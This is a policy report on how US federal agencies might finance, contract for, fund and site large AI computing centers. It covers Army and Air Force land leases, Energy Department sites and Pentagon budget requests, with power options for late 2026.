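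As of early December 2026, the 100,000-GPU center is still a proposal. Argonne has published questions and answers about the request but does not appear to have named an investor since the deadline. On October 8, NVIDIA (2026) promised support worth $1 billion over five years for American science and mentioned its work on the department's largest scientific supercomputer at Argonne, but did not announce who would finance it. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported the same day that companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had pledged tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium. Credits are much easier to give than a building because a company can provide them from machines it already has and takes on no construction risk.

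### Leasing military land for a share of the computing

The Army has gone further toward private ownership. On March 26, 2026, it conditionally selected two companies for exclusive negotiations, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas. CyrusOne, a data center company owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, would build on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. MeriTalk reports that the companies would finance, build, operate, maintain and decommission the data centers at no upfront cost to taxpayers. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that the planned leases would last 50 years and that each project is expected to cost billions of dollars.

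The legal basis for these leases is 10 U.S.C. 2667. *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that a lease under this statute normally lasts no more than five years and that the military can revoke it at any time. A data center would be hard to finance on those terms, but the secretary of the military department can approve a longer lease, give up the right to revoke it at will, or both, after finding that this promotes national defense or serves the public interest. The military must also hold a competition for the lease unless it finds a public interest reason not to.

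The tenant pays at least the fair market value of the lease. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the Army would take this payment as access to computing power at Fort Bliss and Dugway. A rough calculation suggests that the Army could get little computing power this way. If the Fort Bliss land rented for $10,000 an acre a year, which is generous for desert, the rent would be $13.8 million a year. At $13,200 per GPU, that would pay for about 1,050 GPUs, roughly half of what an agency would need to serve 10,000 analysts. A 3-gigawatt site, the size the Army has discussed for Fort Bliss, could power about 1.4 million B200s, so the rent would cover less than 0.1% of them.

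The Army must receive at least fair market value for the lease, and it may get much more. A developer might pay extra for a secure site with fewer local zoning obstacles. The key terms in the signed lease are how many current chips the Army receives each year and whether the developer must replace them as they age.

The Army does not appear to have signed either lease. In April, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the Army had no definitive agreement with Carlyle and had not formally asked the local utility for service. In October the two sides were still negotiating over Fort Bliss, according to Infobae's *Tres centros de datos podrían emitir en Texas y Nuevo México* (2026). ProPublica's *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans* found that the Army had released very little information about the project. Pulse 2.0's *U.S. Army* gives the planned start of operations as fiscal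 2027 for Fort Bliss and fiscal 2029 for Dugway. A small first building might be running by the end of fiscal 2027, on September 30, 2027, but a gigawatt-scale site is unlikely to be. Both projects are still proposals, and the House defense bill could stop them.

The developer and its customers bear the loss when chips become outdated, which is an advantage for the Army. But as landlord, the Army has limited control over the computers in a crisis, because the chips belong to the developer, its tenants or their lenders. If the Army ended the lease, it would get its land back, but the computers would stop running when the Army needed them. A useful lease therefore gives the Army the right to buy more computing power in an emergency, ahead of commercial tenants and at a price agreed in advance.

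Army leases also differ in what they provide. In its November 2026 offer of land at nine bases, the Army requires emergency electricity as part of the rent and makes no commitment to buy computing, according to Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026). Tenants must post a bond or letter of credit to cover the cost of dismantling the project, without deducting the equipment's scrap value. This protects the Army from being left with an abandoned data center, but an agency that expects to keep the machines when the lease ends would need to negotiate a separate right to buy them.

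The National Law Review describes the results of the 2025 offers of military land to developers as mixed, because companies could build on private land without federal leasing restrictions, environmental reviews or base security rules. It suggests that local opposition to data centers elsewhere may now make bases more appealing.

### Renting from a commercial cloud

In November 2025 Amazon pledged to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, with construction to begin in 2026. It plans to add almost 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud data centers. GovCloud handles sensitive but unclassified work. At 2.15 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling, 1.3 gigawatts could power about 600,000 B200s, more than the roughly 490,000 that the Pentagon's $29.5 billion might buy.

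The comparison is less favorable to the cloud than it looks. The "up to" $50 billion is a limit, and Amazon can spend less if agencies don't sign enough contracts. Amazon also did not say how much of the capacity would be in the classified regions. Agencies will eventually pay for the investment through their bills, but they don't need billions of dollars before construction starts, and if demand is low, Amazon is left with the unused capacity.

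Amazon owns the facility, so when a contract ends the agency loses access and has to move its data, software and models. Moving is easiest if the agency has kept its programs portable and tested them on another provider's chips. Fine-tuned models are a particular problem because the agency may own its documents but lack the right or the technical means to take the model's weights elsewhere, so the contract has to provide both.

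Renting protects an agency from obsolescence only if the contract is short. An agency that reserves 10,000 GPUs of a specific model for five years at a fixed price takes on nearly the same risk as an owner, but has no hardware when the contract ends. The agency can instead reserve a level of performance and require newer chips at set dates, or have the contract price fall with the market price.

### Getting priority without owning the machine

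An agency can sign a priority-access agreement, in which a company promises capacity on demand in return for steady business or a yearly fee. The military has had a similar arrangement with airlines, the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, since the early 1950s. Airlines commit aircraft for emergencies and get preference for the military's peacetime business. The Pentagon called on them in the 1990–91 Gulf War, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul.

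For AI, the company might promise 20,000 GPUs within three days. Training jobs are the best ones to interrupt because developers regularly save their progress and can resume later with little lost work, whereas stopping inference cuts off users at once. The agreement should state the type of chip, the notice period, the price, and the penalty for failing to deliver. It should also name a backup site far from the first, in case of an attack on the region. Nieberg cites a report by The Guardian that Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

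Computing is harder than aircraft to requisition for classified work, because an ordinary data center is not ready for top secret data, while a cargo plane can carry military equipment on the day it arrives. The agency has to pay in advance for secure rooms, cleared staff and separate networks. The agreement can then cover the chips in those rooms, and other cleared customers use those chips in normal times.

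The government also has emergency powers under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them ahead of others. Commerce Department rules rate these orders DX or DO. Companies must put DX orders first, then DO orders, then unrated ones. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted AI orders to have the DX rating. A rating could move an agency to the front of Nvidia's queue, but the agency would still have to pay for its order and would still need a secure building. Congress also has to renew most of the act's powers periodically.

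Outright seizure is a much weaker option. The act's original power to requisition property expired in 1953. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. An agency that expects to need a company's machines in a crisis should negotiate for them beforehand.

### How the JEDI contract collapsed

In July 2018 the Pentagon asked for bids on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a cloud for work ranging from unclassified to top secret. One company would win the whole contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

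Oracle challenged the plan before the Pentagon had chosen anyone, and lost. The Pentagon chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued the next month, alleging that the Pentagon had made scoring errors and that President Trump had interfered. In February 2020 a judge stopped work on the contract after finding that Amazon would probably succeed on one point, its challenge to the Pentagon's assessment of the storage Microsoft had offered in one pricing scenario. The Pentagon reviewed the bids and chose Microsoft again that September. In April 2021 the judge refused to dismiss the claims of political interference, so the case could now last much longer.

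The Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021, saying that the contract no longer met its needs. In December 2022, more than four years after first requesting bids for JEDI, it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, worth up to $9 billion.

Microsoft never got to show whether it could do the work under JEDI. The size of the award gave each losing bidder a strong reason to sue, and a dispute over one storage item was enough to halt the whole project while the technology kept changing. A similar delay would be worse for an AI machine. At its recent pace, the record for the largest AI data center would grow about 35-fold in three years, the time between JEDI's request for bids and its cancellation.

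Under the replacement contract, the four companies compete for individual orders, and federal law restricts protests against orders more tightly than protests against the original award. A mistake on one order need not stop the others. An agency can hold a separate competition for each training cluster, but it can't split one cluster among suppliers without losing the fast network that makes it one machine. The Pentagon could hold separate competitions for the AI Arsenal's clusters because it plans several sites. The Army has also kept its Fort Bliss and Dugway projects with different developers, so trouble with Carlyle would not by itself stop CyrusOne's project.

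### Choosing among the five

The table gives the usual answers. Where a project's terms are not public, it shows what the agency would have to negotiate.

| Arrangement and example | Who pays first | Who holds title | Priority in a crisis | Who bears obsolescence | When the contract ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright purchase: AI Arsenal (proposed) | Agency | Agency | Agency | Agency | Agency keeps the site and machines |
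| Shared investment: Lux (operating) | Agency and vendor | Negotiated | Agency for its own share; the rest negotiated | Both | Negotiated |
| Private financing: Argonne center (proposed) | Investors | Probably investors; government keeps the land | Whoever reserved capacity | Investors, unless customers sign long fixed contracts | Transfer, renewal or removal |
| Enhanced use lease: Fort Bliss, Dugway (proposed) | Developer | Developer or tenants; Army keeps the land | Commercial tenants, except for the Army's share | Developer and tenants | Developer dismantles the site unless the lease provides otherwise |
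| Commercial cloud: Amazon expansion (pledged) | Provider | Provider | Set by contract | Provider on short contracts, agency on long fixed ones | Agency moves its data and models |

Buying the machine outright is best for sensitive work that will keep it busy for years, if the agency has money to replace the chips. Nuclear weapons simulation is the clearest example. Shared investment suits open science, where the vendor can use the other half of the machine without seeing anything secret and the agency can accept the vendor's choice of chips.

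Even when an agency has a site and a supplier, private financing on laboratory land makes sense only once a creditworthy customer has agreed to pay for a large part of the capacity. An enhanced use lease is a good way to earn something from unused land, but it suits an urgent need for computing only if it guarantees a useful number of chips. Commercial cloud is the best starting point for inference and for uncertain demand. Agencies that can't tolerate a shortage should pay to reserve capacity.

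An agency can also mix these arrangements. For example, it could own the land, the secure building and the power connection, which last for decades, and rent GPUs on contracts of two or three years. The chip supplier would then bear more of the risk that the chips become obsolete, and the agency could use the same building for the next supplier's machines.

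## Securing the money

Almost every way of getting an AI computer, including renting one, requires money from Congress. By early December 2026, Congress had provided no money for the two largest federal requests for AI computing, $46.0 billion for the Department of Defense and $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy. Both departments had tried to avoid competing for new money in the yearly spending bills.

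### The routes to funding and what a stopgap blocks

Agencies normally get their money through yearly appropriations. Congress is supposed to pass 12 spending bills before the fiscal year starts on October 1. These bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the majority party usually needs some minority votes. The money comes in separate accounts that expire at different times. The Pentagon typically has one year to commit operating money, three years for equipment and five for construction. This is awkward for a data center, which needs a building, chips and operators at the same time.

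Congress can also provide mandatory funding through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution telling committees how much they may spend, and the committees then write the bill. In Federal News Network's *DoD's $961 billion budget hinges on one-time reconciliation bill* (2025), a defense official described this funding as "10-year money with a lot more flexibility" than regular funds and "often colorless", meaning that the Defense Department can use it across categories such as equipment and research. Representative Chrissy Houlahan called the money "a blank check".

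In its first attempt to get money through reconciliation, the Pentagon sought $113.3 billion for its fiscal 2026 plans, and the law that President Trump signed in July 2025 provided $152.4 billion. For fiscal 2027, it requested $350 billion through reconciliation.

A third route is to redirect uncommitted money from an earlier law. The fiscal 2026 energy spending law redirected $5.164 billion from the 2021 infrastructure act, including about $3.1 billion for nuclear reactor projects, according to Mondaq's *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Energy Funding Bill* (2026). Redirecting money lets an agency start something new without raising its total budget, but it works only once, and some members of Congress defend the programs that lose the money.

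When the annual spending bills are late, Congress passes a continuing resolution, which holds agencies at last year's funding level and generally bars new programs. The current one expires on December 11. As of November 30, none of the 12 bills had become law and the Senate had not passed any, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, who expects another continuing resolution to last "until sometime in February or March". The White House has suggested that it run until March 31.

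Under a continuing resolution, an existing program can continue at last year's funding level, but a new one can't start. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* found no money for Sovereign AI Infrastructure in fiscal 2025 or 2026, so that level is zero. A continuing resolution through March 31 would last for half the fiscal year. In that time, the record size for a private AI data center would grow by about 80% at its recent pace.

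Congress can write exceptions, called anomalies, into a continuing resolution. The White House has asked for several, including $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense system and more than $21 billion for two submarine programs, but AI computing does not appear in press accounts of the list. So an agency planning a new facility should try to get a small regular appropriation a year early, so that a continuing resolution would at least pay for design work and staff.

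### What the Pentagon's $46.0 billion contains

The Pentagon's plan totals $46.0 billion. The other two figures in circulation, $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion, are parts of that total, as the detailed tables in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) show.

| Budget line | Request |
|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, major equipment | $29.5 billion |
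| Defense Information Systems Agency, operations | $12.3 billion |
| Defense Information Systems Agency, equipment | $4.2 billion |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, total | $46.0 billion |

The overview doesn't use the name AI Arsenal, but its largest line exactly matches the spending plan that DefenseScoop reported for that initiative. Adding the AI Arsenal to Sovereign AI Infrastructure therefore almost certainly counts $29.5 billion twice. Defence Blog undercounted by treating the $4.2 billion line as the whole program, probably because it is the only one of the three lines that has the program's name. That line would go to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks.

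DefenseScoop also reported that the AI Arsenal money would help set up a National Security Investment Fund. The overview lists that fund as a separate $1.0 billion item in the same equipment line, which is probably why DefenseScoop linked the two.

The plan includes investment in some facilities that contractors own and operate, although "sovereign" suggests that the government would own everything. It also covers regional computing centers in the United States and abroad, and small computers in containers for units in the field. The overview does not divide the $46.0 billion among these uses.

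The AI Arsenal includes new secure data centers, but all of its money is in an equipment account, which is also unusual. The $350 billion package has only $407 million for military construction, all of it for Golden Dome. Mandatory money is flexible, so the Pentagon might be able to pay for the buildings from an equipment account. In the regular budget, Congress normally approves military construction project by project, so the Pentagon would probably have to name each site and price each building.

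### How the reconciliation plan stalled

The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee was among the first to object. It called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*, and argued that recurring purchases belong in the yearly bills. In July, House Republicans proposed a much smaller reconciliation bill with $60 billion for defense. Defense Daily's *House Republicans’ Blueprint For Reconciliation 3.0 Includes $60 Billion For Defense* notes that this was slightly less than the administration wanted for the Iran war alone, so it left no room for data centers.

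The administration kept trying to secure the money. At a closed briefing in August, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Republican senators that the country needed to spend heavily on AI, according to *Pentagon seeks 4th budget reconciliation package on military funds* (Gökmen, 2026). Senate Majority Leader John Thune had not endorsed even the smaller House plan. On October 14, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to pursue at least $350 billion "regardless of what happens in the midterms", as *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (Defense Daily, 2026) reports.

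Democrats then won both chambers. On November 23 Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reports that the senator expected the final defense total to be closer to $1 trillion than to the administration's $1.5 trillion.

Coons belongs to the party that opposed the package, but the timing supports his view. Republicans lose control of Congress on January 3, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026), and they had not advanced a bill for the $350 billion by mid-November. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported on November 30 that Senate Republicans were open to negotiating defense money with Democrats instead of passing a party-line bill. The $46.0 billion request was therefore still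 pending in early December, but it had almost no chance of passing in its original form. From January the Pentagon will need Democratic votes, whichever route it uses.

Senate appropriators have already moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into their draft of the regular defense bill. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists Golden Dome, autonomous systems and munitions among the priorities the money would fund, but not AI computing. Golden Dome would get $9.4 billion, about half of what the administration wanted. The absence of AI computing is a bad sign for the AI Arsenal, because the appropriators were evidently willing to move expensive new programs into the regular bill.

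Outsiders can learn much less about the intelligence agencies' funding, because most of their budget is classified. The New York Times reported in 2026 that the White House had approved $9 billion for the agencies to catch up on AI, and the House blueprint in July included $13 billion for intelligence of all kinds. Neither figure shows that Congress has provided money for AI computing.

### The Energy Department's hydrogen money

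The Department of Energy asked for $1.2 billion for its Office of AI and Quantum, which it set up in late 2025. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the money would come from hydrogen hub funds in the 2021 infrastructure act, so it would not count toward the department's budget total. It would support three supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice, as well as operations, laboratory upgrades and quantum computing, so $1.2 billion is not the purchase price of the three machines.

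The White House counted seven supercomputers, most likely because it included every machine the two laboratories had announced with their vendors in October 2025. Argonne had announced five (Equinox, Solstice, Tara, Minerva and Janus) and Oak Ridge two (Lux and Discovery). Nvidia also counted seven that month, but it left out Oak Ridge's AMD machines and included two at Los Alamos. The smaller count is the right one for judging the $1.2 billion.

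Both chambers rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The House bill would instead give the Office of Science $8.5 billion, including support for the Genesis Mission, according to *Fleischmann Remarks at Rules Committee on H.R. 9022*. That is about $1.4 billion more than the $7.14 billion the administration requested for the office, and the increase is larger than the $1.2 billion the House refused the new office. The House was willing to spend the money, but through an established office and across many fields.

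News accounts give the proposed cut to the Office of Science as either 13% or 15%. Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026) reports that the office received $8.4 billion for fiscal 2026, which makes the cut 15%, the figure in *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics. Zhang describes a cut of $1.1 billion, or 13%, which implies a starting point of about $8.25 billion. The gap of roughly $150 million matches the amount of reused infrastructure money that went to science that year, so Zhang's figure probably leaves that money out.

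The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft energy bill on November 12. The committee recommended a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three of the department's offices, FedScoop reports. That is 39% of the $1.2 billion the department requested, but the two figures measure different things. The request was for extra money, mainly for computing, while the ceiling covers all Genesis work in those offices, and the department could spend less.

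The House and Senate still have to agree on a final bill, and until they do, the laboratories operate at fiscal 2026 funding levels. Gil, the mission's director, told FedScoop that the mission is "limited by funding" and that he has no higher priority than persuading Congress.

### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

If Congress provides little new money for Genesis, the department has to fund it from budgets that already support other scientists. Almeida (2026) made the most serious accusation, that the department had moved money from nuclear physics to Genesis. Congress had kept the science budget roughly steady, but Almeida wrote that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their program budgets would fall by about a third for fiscal 2026. His article appeared on the blog of Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing tools.

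*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil disputed similar claims that his office was diverting research funds. A company blog is also weak evidence for such a large cut.

Some shift toward AI is nevertheless likely. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the department announced $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, mostly at national laboratories. That is almost 4% of the Office of Science budget. Because the budget is nearly flat, the office could pay for these awards only by spending less on something else, unless they replaced AI work it had already planned. Almeida's claim about nuclear physics would be easy to check if the department published what each research program received in 2026 alongside the amounts Congress intended.

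In its fiscal 2027 request, the department openly said that combining "several core research efforts" in computing would allow more investment in supercomputers, quantum science and AI. It also proposed cutting nuclear physics by 9% and biological and environmental research by 54%. Congress can reject these requests, and the House bill rejects the overall cut. The Senate's ceiling would also limit how much the three offices could move to Genesis.

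### Running costs

Requests for new computers often give the purchase price but leave out electricity, staff, repairs and replacement chips. Both of these requests are better than usual because they include some operating money. The $12.3 billion for operations is 27% of the Pentagon's total.

Most of the $12.3 billion can't be for electricity. Even the roughly 490,000 GPUs that $29.5 billion might buy would use only about $500 million to $700 million of electricity a year, so the $12.3 billion would cover at least 17 years. Some of it is probably for computing at contractor-owned sites, because agencies usually pay for services from operating accounts.

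The bigger problem is that reconciliation and reused hydrogen money are one-time sources, while a computer costs money every year. Suppose $20 billion of the AI Arsenal goes to chips and servers that last five years. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, equally fast replacements would then cost about $2.7 billion, but the leading private computers would be far faster by then. Spending $20 billion again would mean setting aside $4 billion a year, nearly half the current budget of the Office of Science, and even that might not maintain the Pentagon's position relative to them.

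Operating costs are also large at the Energy Department's scale. Electricity for one machine with 100,000 GPUs would cost $100 million to $140 million a year, or 21% to 30% of the Senate's ceiling for all Genesis work. If an agency has no budget for electricity in the second year, it must take the money from research or leave chips idle. A reviewer should ask which account will pay for electricity after the first appropriation runs out.

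### From a request to a payment

Announcements often mix up money at different stages. Sovereign AI Infrastructure had reached only the first of the five stages in early December 2026.

| Stage | What has happened | Sovereign AI Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The president has asked Congress for the money | $46.0 billion |
| Authorized | Congress has approved the program and perhaps set a spending limit | None |
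| Appropriated | A law lets the agency commit money | None |
| Obligated | The agency has signed a contract or placed an order | None |
| Spent | The government has paid the bill | None |

Authorization would probably have come in the annual defense authorization act. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate version leaves out the $350 billion. This omission alone would not stop the project, because a reconciliation law can both create and fund a program.

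By the end of fiscal 2026, the Pentagon had obligated $148.5 billion of the $152.4 billion it received under the 2025 reconciliation law, according to The Vanguard's *Pentagon obligated $148.5B of $152.4B in OBBBA funding* (2026). It had not necessarily paid that much. The department obligates money when it signs a contract and pays as the work gets done, and for a data center the gap between the two can last years. The Pentagon's chief financial officer described the $152.4 billion as "authorized", although the law had appropriated it, so even official statements need checking against the law.

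Words such as "committed" and "pledged" don't correspond to any of the five stages. FedScoop reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis, and companies have added $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support. AIP reported in July that the Defense Department was "on track" to commit over $200 million from fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion from a later budget, which Congress has not yet passed.

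## Choosing a site and supplying it with power and cooling

Even when an agency or its partner has the money, the machine still needs a site. The 100,000-GPU example needs about 215 megawatts, and the largest private campuses need about five times as much. The federal government owns a lot of land, but very little of it already has that much power available.

### What rules a site out

Whether a site will work depends on eight criteria. They are ranked below by judgment, based on the federal offers since 2025, because nobody has published a count of the sites that failed each one. Problems near the top of the list are harder to fix with money. For example, a developer can often lay fiber within a year, but can't get a long new transmission line in two years at any price.

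1. Power by a given date. A utility or generator supplier has to commit to a number of megawatts and a date, and that date must fall before the chips arrive.
2. Transmission. A large site needs high-voltage lines nearby. Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* describes 220- and 500-kilovolt service just outside the fence of that California base. Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky has a 69-kilovolt line, which would typically carry only tens of megawatts.
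3. Land. The Abilene campus fits about 1.2 gigawatts on 1,000 acres. At that density the example machine needs about 180 acres, plus room for any power plant.
4. Cooling water. A dry site can still work, but the cooling system costs more and uses more electricity.
5. Fiber. A missing connection usually adds cost but not years.
6. Security perimeter. Classified work needs guarded space around the building. At Fort Hood the Army has considered land within half a mile of homes and businesses, according to Nieberg.
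7. Environmental condition. Contaminated groundwater, protected species and historic sites limit where a developer can dig.
8. Local consent. It comes last only because the land is federal. On private land it now belongs near the top.

### From 16 Energy Department sites to four

In April 2025 the Department of Energy named 16 of its sites as candidates for private AI data centers and asked companies for ideas. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* set a target of starting construction by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027.

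In July the Department of Energy narrowed the list to Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, a former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which once produced material for nuclear weapons. *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) gives little explanation beyond describing the four as well situated for data centers and new power plants. Companies' responses influenced the choice, but the announcement includes no scores, so outsiders can't tell why the department passed over the other twelve sites. One of them, a former enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, has since attracted a bigger project than any of the four.

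| Site | Proposals due | Developer | Plan | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | November 2025 | None announced | None announced | Offered |
| Oak Ridge | December 2025 | None | Two parcels, 245 acres | Offers turned down for now |
| Savannah River | December 2025 | Amentum | 1 GW data center, about 2 GW of generation | Proposed, in lease talks |
| Paducah | January 2026 | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW campus, 2 GW of gas, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Proposed |
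| Portsmouth (not one of the four) | – | SB Energy, with the utility AEP | 10 GW data center, 9.2 GW of gas | Proposed |

The Idaho site has by far the most land but has made the least progress. Its managers had identified nearly 44,000 acres for possible leasing, which could hold about 53 gigawatts of data centers at Abilene's density. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* puts the offer at up to 100,000 acres. But the department would not share its electricity network, water rights or fiber, so developers had to find their own, buying the water rights on the open market. The department planned to choose developers by December 19, 2025, according to Exchange Monitor, but does not appear to have announced any in the year since.

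Oak Ridge, by contrast, had only two small parcels. At Abilene's density they could hold about 290 megawatts if no land were set aside for a power plant, and 83 of their acres lie in a national historical park. *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reports that the department received proposals but decided to concentrate on the Portsmouth and Paducah leases. A spokesman gave no further reason. The size of the parcels is a plausible reason, since a single lease in Ohio or Kentucky covers many times as much power.

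In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration selected the engineering contractor Amentum for an AI data center project at Savannah River, but the selection only lets Amentum negotiate a lease. The project would run on gas at first and on nuclear power later, according to the agency's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026).

Paducah is the best documented of the four. The old plant left behind transmission lines, a water treatment plant, fiber and roads. POWER Magazine's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* describes 4.6 gigawatts of dedicated generation, but 2.6 of those are batteries, which only store electricity. The 2 gigawatts of gas would exceed the campus's full demand by only 11%, so the campus would probably draw power from the grid whenever a large gas unit was down for maintenance.

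The project could also fall behind schedule for several reasons. When the partners announced it in July 2026, they had not signed the final documents, and Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power contract. Brookfield was still talking to possible customers, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026). The department expects construction to finish in 2031, and the developers expect 2032. Either date is at least four years after the department's original target for operation.

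Oak Ridge may still get a data center as part of a nuclear energy campus. On December 1, 2026, the department chose Tennessee, Utah and Oklahoma to begin drafting agreements for these campuses, which may include data centers. Tennessee's bid centers on Oak Ridge, according to Patel (2026) in *Five States Emerge as Finalists for DOE’s Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses*. Idaho was not chosen, but its governor's office told Boise State Public Radio that talks continue (*Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus*, 2026).

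### The Army's nine bases

Every proposal under the Army's offer of November 19, 2026, must include a power plant, according to the notice on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, quoted in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). Developers may propose the plant alone or with a data center, and the Army prefers the combination. An earlier offer in June was for power plants only.

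The developer must supply the Army base with backup power within one hour of any grid outage and maintain it for at least 14 days, though the Army prefers up to 90. According to Holland & Knight, the power plant must be able to run disconnected from the grid and cut power to some customers, so a developer could presumably switch off the data center to keep the base running. Batteries alone won't meet the requirement. A base that uses 50 megawatts would need 16,800 megawatt-hours over 14 days, while Paducah's planned batteries would hold about 10,400 if they can run for four hours at full output, a common design.

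TechRadar's *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* gives details for five of the nine bases. The last column below applies Abilene's density to all the land at each base. These figures are upper limits, because the power plant needs space and some parcels are small.

| Base | Land | Known features | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Rucker, Alabama | 903 acres | Local electricity and gas suppliers | 1,080 MW |
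| Tooele Army Depot, Utah | 632 acres in three parcels | Contaminated groundwater, 8-inch gas pipeline | 760 MW |
| Sierra Army Depot, California | 445 acres in four parcels | Access to an interstate gas pipeline | 530 MW |
| Fort Bragg, North Carolina | 385 acres in three parcels | Forest, high water risk | 460 MW |
| Blue Grass Army Depot, Kentucky | 358 acres | 69-kilovolt line, no water distribution | 430 MW |

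Only Fort Rucker has room for a one-gigawatt facility, and only if almost all its land were used for computing. Several bases have room for the 215-megawatt example. At Tooele, fuel supply is a tighter limit than land. Efficient gas plants burn about 150 million cubic feet of gas a day to generate a gigawatt, and an eight-inch pipeline usually carries at most a third of that.

The other four bases are Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, Fort Hood in Texas and Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington. Proposals for all nine sites are due on January 18, 2027, and no developer has been chosen for any of them. Developers must show how they would meet the data center's full power demand within five years of signing a lease. A site leased in early 2028 could meet that schedule and still not reach full power until 2033. These sites therefore can't help an agency that needs computing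 this decade, unless a developer moves much faster than the Army requires.

### The Air Force's sites

In October 2025 the Air Force offered land at Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey and Robins in Georgia. It set minimums of $500 million and 100 megawatts per project and kept first claim on any electricity generated on site, according to MeriTalk. Edwards offered more than 1,900 acres across five sites, with high-voltage service at the base boundary and a gas pipeline to the base. Judging by these features, it seems a better location than any of the five Army bases in the table.

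The Air Force was offering land for AI data centers. Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the centers would mainly serve commercial customers, and that the Air Force neither requires nor guarantees any military use of them. Each bidder had to plan for the effects on local power and water.

The Air Force planned to approve its choice for Edwards by January 12, 2026. In April it turned to three more installations, all in Alaska, and announced an online briefing for developers, according to ClearanceJobs' *Air Force Eyes Arctic AI Boom With New Data Center Push* (2026). Cold air makes cooling cheap there, but remote bases tend to have weak grids. CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission leasing land for data centers* lists military leasing efforts "so far in Texas, Utah and Alaska". The list omits all five of the 2025 bases, which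 suggests that those offers had made little progress.

### Power options by time to delivery

The times below are rough and assume a site that needs hundreds of megawatts.

| Option | Likely delivery | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, with spare capacity nearby | 1 to 3 years | Few such places remain; the utility may cut supply at peak times |
| Grid, with a new long-distance line | About 10 years | Route disputes and permits |
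| Small gas turbines or engines on site | Months to 2 years | Pollution, lawsuits, higher fuel use |
| Large gas plant on site | 4 to 6 years | Turbine shortage, pipeline capacity |
| Existing or restarted nuclear plant | 1 to 3 years | Few plants, mostly far from federal sites; takes supply from other customers |
| Small reactors | Early 2030s at best | Unproven cost and schedule |

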